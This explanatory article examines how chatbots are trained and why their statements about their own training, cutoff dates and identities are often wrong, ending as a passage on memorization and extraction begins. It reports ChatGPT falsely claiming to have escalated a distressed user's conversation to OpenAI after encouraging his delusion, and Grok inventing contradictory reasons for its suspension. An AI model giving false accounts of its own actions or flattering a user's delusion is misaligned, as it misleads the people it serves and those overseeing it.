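# What Chatbots Know About Their Own Training, and What Developers Disclose About It

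## How a chatbot is trained and what it has to hand when it answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. A developer trains the model by running an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its predictions. The finished model consists of the resulting weights. When users ask what text a chatbot was trained on, it answers as fluently as it does on any other subject. How reliable the answer is depends on what the model can draw on when writing it, which depends on how the developer built it.

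Commercial developers describe how they build their chatbots only in outline. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic calls the training data a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is material generated by other models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, has published almost everything about its Olmo 3 models, so they are a good example for following the process from beginning to end.

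### From collected text to finished weights

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the work from the first web crawl onwards. The team gathered web pages, computer code, Wikipedia, mathematical text and scientific PDFs, then discarded much of it. For example, Ai2's crawler collected 238 million PDFs, and 108 million remained after the team removed spam, foreign-language files, near-duplicates, documents that exposed private details, and files heavy with tables or numbers. A classifier sorted the web pages by topic and quality. To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many very small models on different blends and used the results to predict the best one. It then repeated the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. This produced a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The decisions behind the corpus, including what the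 team discarded and why, are recorded in Ai2's files and code, and no later step copies them into the model.

Pretraining comes next and takes up most of the training time. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about nine and a half days on 512 graphics processors and then 35 days on 1,024. That is roughly 170 tokens for every weight, far too many for the weights to hold a copy of the text. Models do memorize some passages word for word, but the weights contain no index of which document each thing was learned from, and the documents themselves stay on the developer's disks.

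Ai2 then trained the model in two shorter stages. The first used 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code, question answering and step-by-step reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of that material synthetic, and models from OpenAI and Alibaba generated parts of it. The second stage used long documents, so that the model could handle about 65,000 tokens at once. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with another question, as Šekrst remarks in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026).

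Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It begins with example dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from far less text. For Olmo 2, the previous generation, Šekrst puts the dialogues at about 0.65 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining. Šekrst found that talking in the first person as an AI became the model's default at this stage, because such language is far more common in the example dialogues than in pretraining text. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a corpus that predates most chatbot transcripts, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a corpus close to the one Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 2. It occurs between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues for Tülu 3, another Ai2 chatbot. Ai2 adapted these dialogues for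 Olmo 2. Šekrst's models are small, with at most 1.4 billion weights, so the finding about behaviour may not carry over to the largest chatbots.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. In the older method, people pick the better answer, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the pairs, without a reward model.

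Reinforcement learning comes last. The model attempts many problems, a scoring rule grades each attempt (for mathematics or code, typically a program that checks the result), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training leaves only changed weights in the model, while the dialogues, the pairs and the scoring rules stay with the developer. *Tulu 3* (2024), for example, lists the reward model as a separate download from the chatbot. The reasoning version of the larger Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of pretraining to the last evaluation, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

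### What ships and what stays behind

To put a chatbot into service, a developer loads the weights onto servers and adds other software around them. That software can make two products from one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model sold with two levels of safeguards. The model does not use the corpus, the training code or the reward rules to produce answers, so the developer does not ship them with it. Ai2 has put Olmo 3's data, code, logs and intermediate versions online, but a copy of Olmo 3 running on a laptop cannot access those files unless somebody connects it to them.

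How much people outside the company can learn about a model's training depends heavily on what the developer publishes, and "open" can refer to two levels of publication. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training data secret. A fully open model comes with its training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The audit *What Carries Forward?* (2026) makes a similar distinction among 41 releases from 17 model families, counting 27 as open-weight and 14 as open-source or reproducible. The releases were selected for the audit, so the ratio is not a guide to the market as a whole. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompany two recent fully open releases, each with checkpoints from the separate stages of training. Tülu 3 falls in between, because Ai2 published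 all of its post-training data but built it on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model whose pretraining data Meta has not released.

### While the chatbot talks

A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while it talks to users. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) compares the model to a function that takes in text, returns a likely continuation, keeps no memory of earlier calls, and is unchanged afterwards. He quotes an Anthropic engineer who wrote that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same Claude 3 file, which never changes.

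Anything specific to a conversation therefore has to be in the context, the text the model can read while it answers. The context consists of the conversation so far, any instructions the developer has placed before it, and whatever the model's tools return. Features marketed as "memory" work through the context too. Willison explains that ChatGPT saves short notes, which the software adds to later conversations. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe Claude's memory as a list in the settings, where the user can edit or delete any item.

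A company can still use conversations as training data later, in a separate process. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company trained on user data. It may use chats and coding sessions if the user sends feedback on them or otherwise allows it, and it may also use material from its employees' work with internal models. So a user who corrects a chatbot today might influence a later model, but the correction doesn't change the current model's weights.

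The context usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator writes and the user does not normally see. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one of its versions, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison points out that the published text also omits the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

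Willison (2026) describes finding the gap again with Claude Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Anthropic had dropped the rules for ending an abusive conversation from the published prompt, but when he asked about them, the model gave detailed rules and attributed them to extra blocks of text that follow the published part. Willison concluded that crucial portions of the prompt remain unpublished. That fits Anthropic's statement about other versions, and a model can repeat text that is in its context. But the model is the only source for the details, and outsiders have no copy of the full prompt to check them against.

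### Four routes from training to an answer

Suppose a user asks Claude Opus 5, "What were you trained on?" A fact about its training can reach the reply by four routes.

**The fact is in the context.** Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in the version of 9 November, gives the end of May 2026 as the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. It lists no datasets, so a reply based on the prompt alone can supply little more than that date. Anthropic also includes a notice about events of June 2026 and adds that "Claude knows about them only from this notice", since they fall after the training-data cutoff. In its public summary, however, Anthropic states that it acquired some of the training data as late as July 2026. Both statements could be true, for instance if the late material consisted of graded answers and contained no news, but Anthropic does not explain the difference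 in either place. It can also be unclear which model is answering, because Anthropic redirects certain questions from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5 and users can switch models mid-conversation.

**A search tool finds it.** With web search on, the model could retrieve the public summary and report what Anthropic discloses: more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, drawn from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), licensed and other private datasets, Anthropic's own web crawler, user conversations, synthetic data and physical texts the company acquired. This would probably be the fullest reply of the four, but it would repeat Anthropic's account and be no more accurate than the original. The search could also just as easily return a page about a different Claude model.

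**The model read it during training.** Opus 5 cannot have learned about its training from the finished summary, because Anthropic dated it 23 July 2026, the day the model went on the European market. The pretraining corpus is more likely to contain text about earlier Claude models, rival chatbots and language models in general, and a reply based on such text may be true of them but false of Opus 5. Developers can fill this gap by training the model on example dialogues about itself. Ai2 did so for Tülu 3, where 220 of 940,000 prompts teach the model who made it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tülu 3 sometimes says Ai2 made other companies' models too. Ignorance probably doesn't explain this error about Claude, because Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023 and the Llama model underlying Tülu 3 has knowledge up to December of that year. A tool that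 matches a model's replies to its training examples linked the false claim to the 220 prompts. The link is a correlation, but it is hard to think of a likelier source.

**Training gave the model a habit that it can describe.** Murray and colleagues noticed that Tülu 3 tends to produce computer code, unasked, when a prompt uses very formal vocabulary. They traced this to the training data, where the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times and a single coding dataset accounts for 85 per cent of the uses. A model that could report such a habit would give a clue to its training data that its developer might never have noticed, let alone published. But Murray and colleagues found the habit through an automated search of thousands of prompts rather than from the model's own account, and a model can have a habit without being able to describe it. Even if its description is accurate, the model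 might have picked it up from a text about chatbots. Šekrst counts a report as evidence about a state only if the report depends on that state, so Opus 5's description of a habit would count only if the habit itself produced the description.

When none of these routes supplies the fact, the model will usually answer anyway. An answer such as "books, websites and other public text" fits almost every chatbot, so it gives users hardly any information about the one they are using.

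Developers publish their own accounts in several forms. A model card is a short document on a model's data, intended use, test results and limits. A system card, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, is a longer document that accompanies a deployed system and focuses on safety tests and safeguards. A training-data summary is a description of the training datasets that the developer must publish by law. Someone outside the company who wants to know how a chatbot was trained can therefore ask the model or the developer, and the question is what each can tell them.

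## What the design of language models implies about self-knowledge

A chatbot with no search tool and nothing useful in its system prompt can draw only on its weights when a user asks about its training. There are three sound reasons to doubt that the weights can supply an answer, though they rule out less than they seem to. The weights are far too small to hold the training corpus, training does not record where their contents came from, and most documents about a model appear after its developer has collected the training data.

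### Storage

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorizing them. As the team enlarged the dataset, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, would hold about 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes.

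A token averages roughly four characters, so 15 trillion tokens fill about 60 terabytes as plain text, some 1,900 times the model's capacity. (Morris and colleagues put the same number of tokens at about 7 terabytes, but that is less than half a byte per token, too little for uncompressed text.) That ratio overstates the gap, because text is predictable and software can compress it. Assuming a good compressor needs one bit per character instead of eight, the corpus shrinks to 7.5 terabytes. This is still about 240 times the model's capacity, which amounts to one bit for every 60 tokens of training text.

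The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million weights, so applying it to 70 billion weights is a long extrapolation. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per weight using invented facts in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. The conclusion holds anywhere in that range. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, and even if training could use all 16 bits to store text, the compressed corpus would be more than 50 times too big to fit.

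A description of the corpus, however, would easily fit in the model. A list of 1,000 dataset names, at 50 characters each, takes up 400,000 bits, less than one part in 600,000 of the model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Limited storage therefore prevents a model from looking things up in its corpus, but the model could still have learned which datasets were in it.

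A model retains very little of the average passage. Morris and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities a model assigns to a passage can show that the passage was in its training data. From their results, they predict that this test does no better than chance once a corpus exceeds about 100 tokens per weight, and the model in the example was trained on 214 tokens per weight. They removed duplicates from their data, so the prediction does not cover passages that occur many times in a corpus.

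### Provenance

In pretraining, the training program repeats one small calculation millions of times. In its simplest form it is:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; x)

Here θ stands for the current weights, θ′ for the new ones and x for a batch of text. L is the loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next tokens a low probability. ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, so the program moves the weights a small distance, set by η, in the opposite direction. Nothing in the formula stands for the text's web address, its licence or the date on which a crawler fetched it. If a newspaper and a pirate site carry the same paragraph, either copy would change the weights in the same way. The next batch changes the same numbers again, and the final weights don't show the separate changes, just as a bank balance doesn't show the individual deposits.

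A model can learn what text from a given source looks like, since news stories often name the newspaper and encyclopedia articles have a recognizable layout. But this doesn't show whether the source was in the model's corpus. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes a model called FalconRW, whose developers excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site. The corpus still contained Wikipedia articles that other websites had copied, so FalconRW could have learned a good deal of Wikipedia's content anyway.

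Reinforcement learning leaves out the rule behind the scores as well. Its basic calculation is:

θ′ = θ + η R ∇log p(y | q)

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using its attempt at a request, the probability it gave that attempt, and the attempt's score. The rule that produced the score does not enter the calculation. Suppose one scoring program gives a point for a correct answer, while another gives a point only if the correct answer is also on its own line. If every correct attempt during training had the answer on its own line, the two programs would produce identical scores and identical weights, and nobody could work out from the model which program the developer had used. If some correct attempts did not, the scores would differ and so would the model's later behaviour, but the model would still never have seen the rule. Preference training has the same limit, because its data record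 which of two answers was preferred but not why. A developer can get round this by writing the rule down and training the model on the document.

### Timing

A model's training data has to exist before the model does. Willison (2023) pointed out in *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself* that ChatGPT could answer detailed questions about GPT-3, because people had been writing about that model for years, but ChatGPT's training data could not include information about what was then OpenAI's newest model.

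This argument is strongest for pretraining. By the time post-training starts, the developer knows what was in the pretraining corpus and could list it in example dialogues, like those used to train Tülu 3 to say who made it. If a model can't describe its pretraining data, that is therefore partly the developer's choice. Other facts, such as the results of tests on the finished model, don't exist until training ends, so the developer can supply them only through the system prompt or a document that a search tool can find.

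The remaining exception is reports on earlier models. These reports can be out of date, but a developer that used Common Crawl for its last model has probably used it again, so an answer based on an old report may well be right.

### Why a model can misstate its own cutoff

The knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends, is a property of the collection as a whole, and no single document needs to mention it. A model could try to infer the date from the latest events it has information about, but its estimate would tend to be too early. People go on writing about an event for years, so any corpus contains relatively little about the last few months before its cutoff.

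The data is also older than the cutoff date suggests. Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's versions a model predicted best. They call that month the effective cutoff. RedPajama, an open model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but it predicted versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia articles in its corpus were versions from before 2023. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates often misses copies with small differences. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that two Olmo 2 models with data up to about 2023 gave a mix of current, outdated and invented answers when asked about facts that change regularly.

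Two teams have compared the training cutoff date a model gives with the one its developer gives and with what the model can answer. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on American share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used 1,713 questions about news events and looked for sudden drops in answer quality.

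| Model | Date the model gives | Date the developer gives | Knowledge of financial data ends | Knowledge of news ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2024 | September 2024 | July–September 2024 | – |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | January–March 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | April–June 2021 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | – | late 2024 |
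| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | – | September 2023 |

The first three models give a cutoff date within a month of the developer's. They probably learned it from text that the developer supplied, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 would not have arrived at those dates from what they can answer about financial data. Grok-4 is off by a year and gpt-oss-120b by almost three. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-120b to be very cautious about what it claims to know, or that the model is poor at assessing itself. But September 2021 is the cutoff that Willison recorded for OpenAI's models in March 2023, so gpt-oss-120b may instead be repeating what its training data contained about its predecessors.

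The last two columns differ by more than two years for Llama 3.3, probably because far more people write about a major news event than about the closing price of a share. Even a correct cutoff is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned about a particular subject. A model's knowledge can also be uneven before its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's answers about news got worse for events from February 2023 onward and collapsed for those from December 2024, just before the January 2025 cutoff that Anthropic gives. Pęzik and colleagues think the two drops may reflect separate phases of training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), by Paleka, Goel and colleagues, warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past the stated cutoff.

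### When a self-report counts as evidence

Giving the right cutoff does not show that a model has any insight into its training, because it may just be repeating what its developer said. Šekrst proposes two conditions that a chatbot's statement about itself must meet to count as evidence. She developed them for claims about consciousness, but they also apply to claims about training.

The reference condition requires the "I" in a statement to refer to the system that produces it. When a base model continues an interview with a nurse, it may write "I trained in Leeds", where "I" refers to the nurse. Šekrst leaves open whether the "I" in a deployed chatbot's answers refers to the chatbot itself. Even if it does, the rest of the sentence may describe another system. If gpt-oss-120b picked up the date in its answer from text about older models, the date is correct for those models but not for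 gpt-oss-120b.

The causation condition requires that the state a statement reports helped produce the statement. Šekrst compares a person who says that it is raining with a recording of the same words. The recording may happen to be right, but it is not evidence of today's weather. Her test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt had stayed the same. Olmo 3 would be correct if it listed Wikipedia among its training data, but it would probably do so even if Ai2 had left Wikipedia out, because so much text about language models mentions Wikipedia. A cutoff date copied from the system prompt depends on what the developer wrote there, so it is evidence of the developer's claim.

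Preference training cannot be relied on to make a chatbot describe its training data accurately. Raters normally compare two answers without seeing the corpus, so they may well reward a plausible account of it over a true one. This applies to denials too. Šekrst argues that a chatbot's trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to have it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's assurance that it was never trained on a user's emails is no better evidence than a claim that it was.

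A model's statements about what it knows can partly meet the causation condition. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick the right value for each financial fact and, in a separate question, to say whether it knew the value. It picked correctly for 95 per cent of the facts it claimed to know and 61 per cent of those it said it did not know, where guessing would have scored about 27 per cent. Its claims carried some information, although its denials were often wrong. The team then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to answer as if it were a date before the outcome. The share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39 per cent to 1 per cent, while its accuracy went from 76 to 75 per cent. GPT-5 may just have been role-playing as instructed, but its claims still changed with almost no change in what it knew.

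### Dispositions left in the weights

The best reply to the three arguments is that they concern records of training, but training also leaves effects. A person can know that they dislike aniseed without remembering the meal that put them off it. Similarly, a model that has come to favour short answers has that tendency in its weights, even if it has no information about the data responsible. The tendency takes up little space, survives without a label for its source, and exists even if nobody has written about the model yet. If the tendency itself leads the model to say "I tend to answer briefly", the statement meets the causation condition.

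Experiments can test whether models are able to detect and report their own internal states. Šekrst cites one encouraging result from Lindsey (2025), who inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it processes text. Models of Anthropic's Opus class reported the concept about 20 per cent of the time under favourable conditions, and almost never reported one that was not there. But Lindsey's patterns were temporary, and a model that can detect them might still be unable to describe a lasting habit that training has built into its weights.

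Even a model's accurate description of its behavior would not show the user what caused that behavior. For example, a model could have learned to answer briefly from raters who preferred brevity, a scoring rule that penalized length, or a large set of terse example dialogues.

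## What deployed chatbots have said about their own training

### Bard and Gmail

Google opened its chatbot Bard to a first group of American and British users in March 2023. Within a day, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, asked it where its dataset came from. Bard listed public sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Overflow, data from partner companies, and "Google's internal data", which it said included Gmail. Crawford posted a screenshot on Twitter. According to AppleInsider, she assumed the answer was "flat out wrong", because otherwise Google would have been crossing legal lines.

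Google replied the same day that Bard "is not trained on Gmail data". Information Age (2023), an Australian technology magazine, reports that Google posted a second denial, which misspelled Bard's name, and then deleted it. *Google says it did not train its AI chatbot Bard on your private emails* quotes a longer statement to The Register, in which Google called Bard's answer an example of the misleading information that language models can present "confidently and convincingly".

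Google's denial is much more credible than Bard's answer. A year earlier, the company had published a breakdown of the pretraining data for LaMDA, the model that Bard then ran on. As Willison quotes it, half of the data was dialogue from public forums, and the rest was a cleaned-up web collection, programming sites, English Wikipedia and other web pages. The shares add up to 100 per cent without any email. Because the breakdown predates Bard's claim, Google had no reason to omit Gmail from it to rebut that claim. Bard's answer was partly right, since the breakdown includes Wikipedia and programming sites, but its wording did not distinguish the true items from the false one.

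Willison adds two reasons for Google not to train on private mail. The people who build a training set have to read samples of it, and Google tightly restricts which employees can see private mail. A model trained on that mail might also repeat one user's messages to another.

The first of those arguments is weaker than it looks. Skiff, which sold a competing email service, pointed out that Google had already trained Smart Compose, Gmail's sentence-completion feature, on users' emails. In a blog post excerpted in beSpacific's *Why won’t Google give a straight answer*, Skiff also noted that Google's denials of using Gmail were always in the present tense. That seems a strained reading of "is not trained on Gmail data", but the point is stronger against a later statement that Google does not use personal Gmail data "to improve Bard". Blake Lemoine, a former Google employee, claimed that Google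 had used Gmail, but The Register reports no evidence from him. The published breakdown covers LaMDA's pretraining, so it doesn't show whether Google added anything afterwards.

Google put the later statement in Bard's FAQ, along with the remark that Bard "does not have the ability to determine these facts". That remark is probably the most useful thing Google wrote about the affair, because it would apply equally if Bard had given a reassuring answer. Bard could have found the LaMDA paper by searching the web, but Willison concludes that it either did not search or misreported what it found.

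Information Age quotes Crawford as saying that researchers like her had no way of knowing what Bard, GPT-4 or Microsoft's chatbot had learned from, because the companies would not say. Users therefore could not check either Bard's claim or Google's, though they could find good reasons to prefer Google's.

The question got more confusing that September, when Google let Bard read a user's Gmail and Drive files while answering. Bard could then correctly quote an email because it was in the context, which would not have been evidence that Google had trained Bard on Gmail. Fortune (2023) reports that Google promised not to let human reviewers see this material or use it for advertising.

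### Models that give the wrong name

A chatbot's name is easier to check than its training data, since outsiders usually know the correct name. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 current models "What model are you?" ten times each. They sent the question through each model's API, the interface that lets other software use a model, and compared the answers with the model name in the request.

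| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 20 | 8.0% |
| Right generation or series only | 32 | 12.8% |
| Right company or family only | 109 | 43.6% |
| Wrong model from the right company | 26 | 10.4% |
| Model from another company | 63 | 25.2% |

The 8 per cent figure makes the models look worse than they are. Four Qwen models, for example, answered only "Qwen" in 39 of 40 attempts, which is incomplete but true. More seriously, 89 answers, or 36 per cent, were false.

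Many models gave the same answer every time, so the 250 answers are closer to 25 observations than to 250. Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax M3 gave all 20 of the exact answers. In all ten of their trials, DeepSeek V4 Flash identified itself as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 5 identified itself as GPT-5. A user who checked Claude's answer by repeating the question would have become more confident in a false answer.

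Other tests have produced better results. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) covers four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, or 98 per cent, although none gave its exact name. By the same generous standard, the models tested by Yan and colleagues named the right company 75 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes in the 2025 trials, but Claude Sonnet 5 later failed, which suggests that accuracy does not always improve from one generation to the next. However, the two tests used different conversations, and a small change in wording could matter a great deal. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) put indirect trick questions to 16 models. The share of conversations with a plainly wrong identity ranged from zero to 82 per cent, and newer versions of Kimi and Qwen did far better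 than older ones.

Chatbots have been making mistakes about their own identity for several years. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, stopping at the first wrong answer. Seven models (26 per cent) gave a wrong answer. This is a share of models, so it can't be compared with a share of answers. They also collected earlier incidents, including one in which Bard said in Chinese that the Chinese company Baidu had developed it, denied that Google had, and maintained this when the user switched to English.

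Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent someone to an OpenAI web page for technical details. Users took this as a clue that Spark might be ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied it and blamed public training data that mentions OpenAI.

Li and colleagues tried to settle such cases by comparing the models' writing styles, for instance how often they use each part of speech. The models that misidentified themselves had clearly different styles, and the team concluded that the wrong names were made up rather than signs of copying. This is a good argument against the suspicion that a company has merely relabelled someone else's model, but a weaker one against the possibility that it trained its own model on ChatGPT's answers, since a few thousand answers could pass on the name without the whole style. Companies do train on one another's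 output, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, but crawlers also unintentionally collect the many ChatGPT conversations on the web. DeepSeek V4 Flash could have picked up the name "GPT-4o mini" either way, and its answer doesn't show which.

A chatbot that contradicts its advertised name is occasionally correct. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) examined 96 services that offered open-weight models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. He identified each model from its one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell", which differ between models and stay fairly stable for each one. In 92 cases the answers matched the advertised model. One service advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its model called itself Gemma 4, a Google model. Its one-word answers matched Gemma's, and the provider billed for exactly the number of tokens that Gemma would have used. Parikh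 needed this evidence to establish that the model had named itself correctly. The case is a small reason for caution about the table above, because Yan and colleagues assumed that the model named in each request was the one that answered.

### False accounts of events and powers

Chatbots also explain things that have happened to them, often without information about the cause. In August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. When users asked why, Grok replied that X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide, according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025). It also cited technical bugs, X's hateful conduct policy, and wrong answers that users had reported. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three explanations that contradicted one another.

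Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok did not know the reason for it. He is very likely right about Grok, because the suspension came after the model's training and Grok could have learned the cause only from its context. But Musk's explanation has little more support than Grok's. RTHK found no official reason, while Gizmodo reports that X vaguely blamed "inappropriate posts", which may not mean the same thing as an error. Users had several explanations from Grok and two from people who might have known the reason, but no record of the decision to check them against.

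A chatbot's false claims about its powers can do more harm than false claims about its past. In 2025, Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada, spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. When he realized that the chatbot had been encouraging a delusion, it told him that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole conversation, found that none of these claims were true.

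Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT had no such function when he was there. The messages were insistent enough that he asked the company whether it had added one since, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. OpenAI told Nolan in a statement that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. The statement does not mention the false reports. Adler said that OpenAI had software that could detect when ChatGPT was agreeing too readily with a user, but had not connected it to its other safety measures. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself and got mostly generic replies.

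This case is better documented than Grok's because a complete transcript exists and OpenAI answered a specific question about what its product could do. Even so, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI for the decisive fact, because the transcript shows that the chatbot promised a review but not whether anyone at the company received a report.

Stories like these reach the public because they are alarming or funny. Few people post a screenshot of a chatbot correctly saying that it can't contact its developer, and hardly any journalists would write about one. The stories therefore show that chatbots can invent such accounts, but not how often they do. The tests of model names do produce rates, because the testers knew the correct answers. For most questions about training data, only the developer knows them, so researchers who asked 25 chatbots about their datasets could check few of the answers.

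There is also little evidence on how many users believe what chatbots tell them about themselves. Li and colleagues surveyed 208 people and found that a chatbot's mistake about its identity damaged their trust more than a logical error or an inconsistent answer. But the survey presented each case as a mistake, so it doesn't show how people react when they have no reason to doubt what a chatbot says about its identity. Adler's hesitation suggests that even expert knowledge offers limited protection against false answers.

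### Where a correct self-description comes from

Developers can teach a model what to say about itself. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same short statement, which gave its name and iFlytek's and described what it could do. This reply might come from example dialogues or from a rule in the surrounding software. Either way, the statement is iFlytek's, so a user who asks Spark whether it is really ChatGPT is in effect rereading the company's denial.

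The Situational Awareness Dataset offers broader evidence that post-training supplies some of this knowledge. *Me, Myself, and AI* introduced the dataset in 2024, with more than 13,000 questions and tasks in seven categories. They test, among other things, whether a model can recognize its own writing, predict its own behaviour, and distinguish a test from a conversation with a real user. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but on some tasks even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell far short of the human baseline. Chat models, which have been post-trained, beat the base models they came from on these questions but not on tests of general knowledge. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. But the results of Yan and colleagues suggest that many current chatbots still lack or get wrong one of the simplest pieces of self-knowledge,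 their own name.

Developers can also put facts about a model in its system prompt, as Anthropic does with Claude Opus 5's knowledge cutoff. In 2023, Willison described how chatbot conversations began with hidden lines such as "You are Assistant, a large language model trained by OpenAI", which gave the model a self-description to continue. Anthropic has also trained Claude on a document about Claude's character, which outsiders later recovered from the model. The Claude apps always include a system prompt, but programs that use the API don't have to, so app users might never see Claude Sonnet 5 call itself GPT-5.

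Parikh found evidence that text is often added to bare questions sent through an API, so testers who use this method may not be seeing only what is in the weights. Providers charge for every token a model reads, so a bill that is too high for the question suggests that someone has added text. He asked a range of models "What is today's date?" without a system prompt. The input came to 12 tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Models divide text into tokens differently, but not differently enough to explain a hundredfold gap. Most of the extra text came from a cache, which stores text the model has already processed, so it was the same on every call. Parikh could not see what it contained, and because he sent everything through OpenRouter, he could not tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

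A normal bill doesn't rule out added information. GPT-5 and four other models gave the correct date both times he asked, although the bill showed only 11 or 12 tokens. The weights cannot supply today's date, so these five models must have received it in some way that wasn't billed. GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models did not give the correct date.

The added text matters for interpreting the identity tests. MiniMax M3 was one of only two models that gave Yan and colleagues its exact name, and it did so all ten times. In Parikh's test, the question about the date used 181 tokens on the same model, about 170 more than on GPT-4o. If the added text begins by stating the model's name, half of the exact answers in the table could be copied from a line the testers never saw. Nobody outside the companies involved can confirm this, but it would explain why MiniMax M3 did so much better than most of its larger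 competitors.

A tester can sometimes remove the added text. One provider of Kimi K2.5 billed for 19 more tokens than its competitors for the same message. The difference fell to one token when Parikh sent his own system prompt, probably because it replaced a default one. When he tried this with two other services, the extra charge did not change.

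## Training text recovered from deployed chatbots

Outsiders can check little of what a chatbot says about its training, because usually only the developer knows the answers. But if a chatbot reproduces a page of its training text, they can compare the page with the original. Recovering training text from a chatbot is called extraction. Researchers have extracted nearly complete novels from commercial chatbots, and one user extracted a document that a developer had not yet published.

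### How long a match has to be

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often conflate. Memorization means that a model's weights hold a piece of training text in some form, while extraction means that the model reproduces that text in its output. Every extracted passage is therefore memorized, but a model can have memorized text that nobody has extracted.

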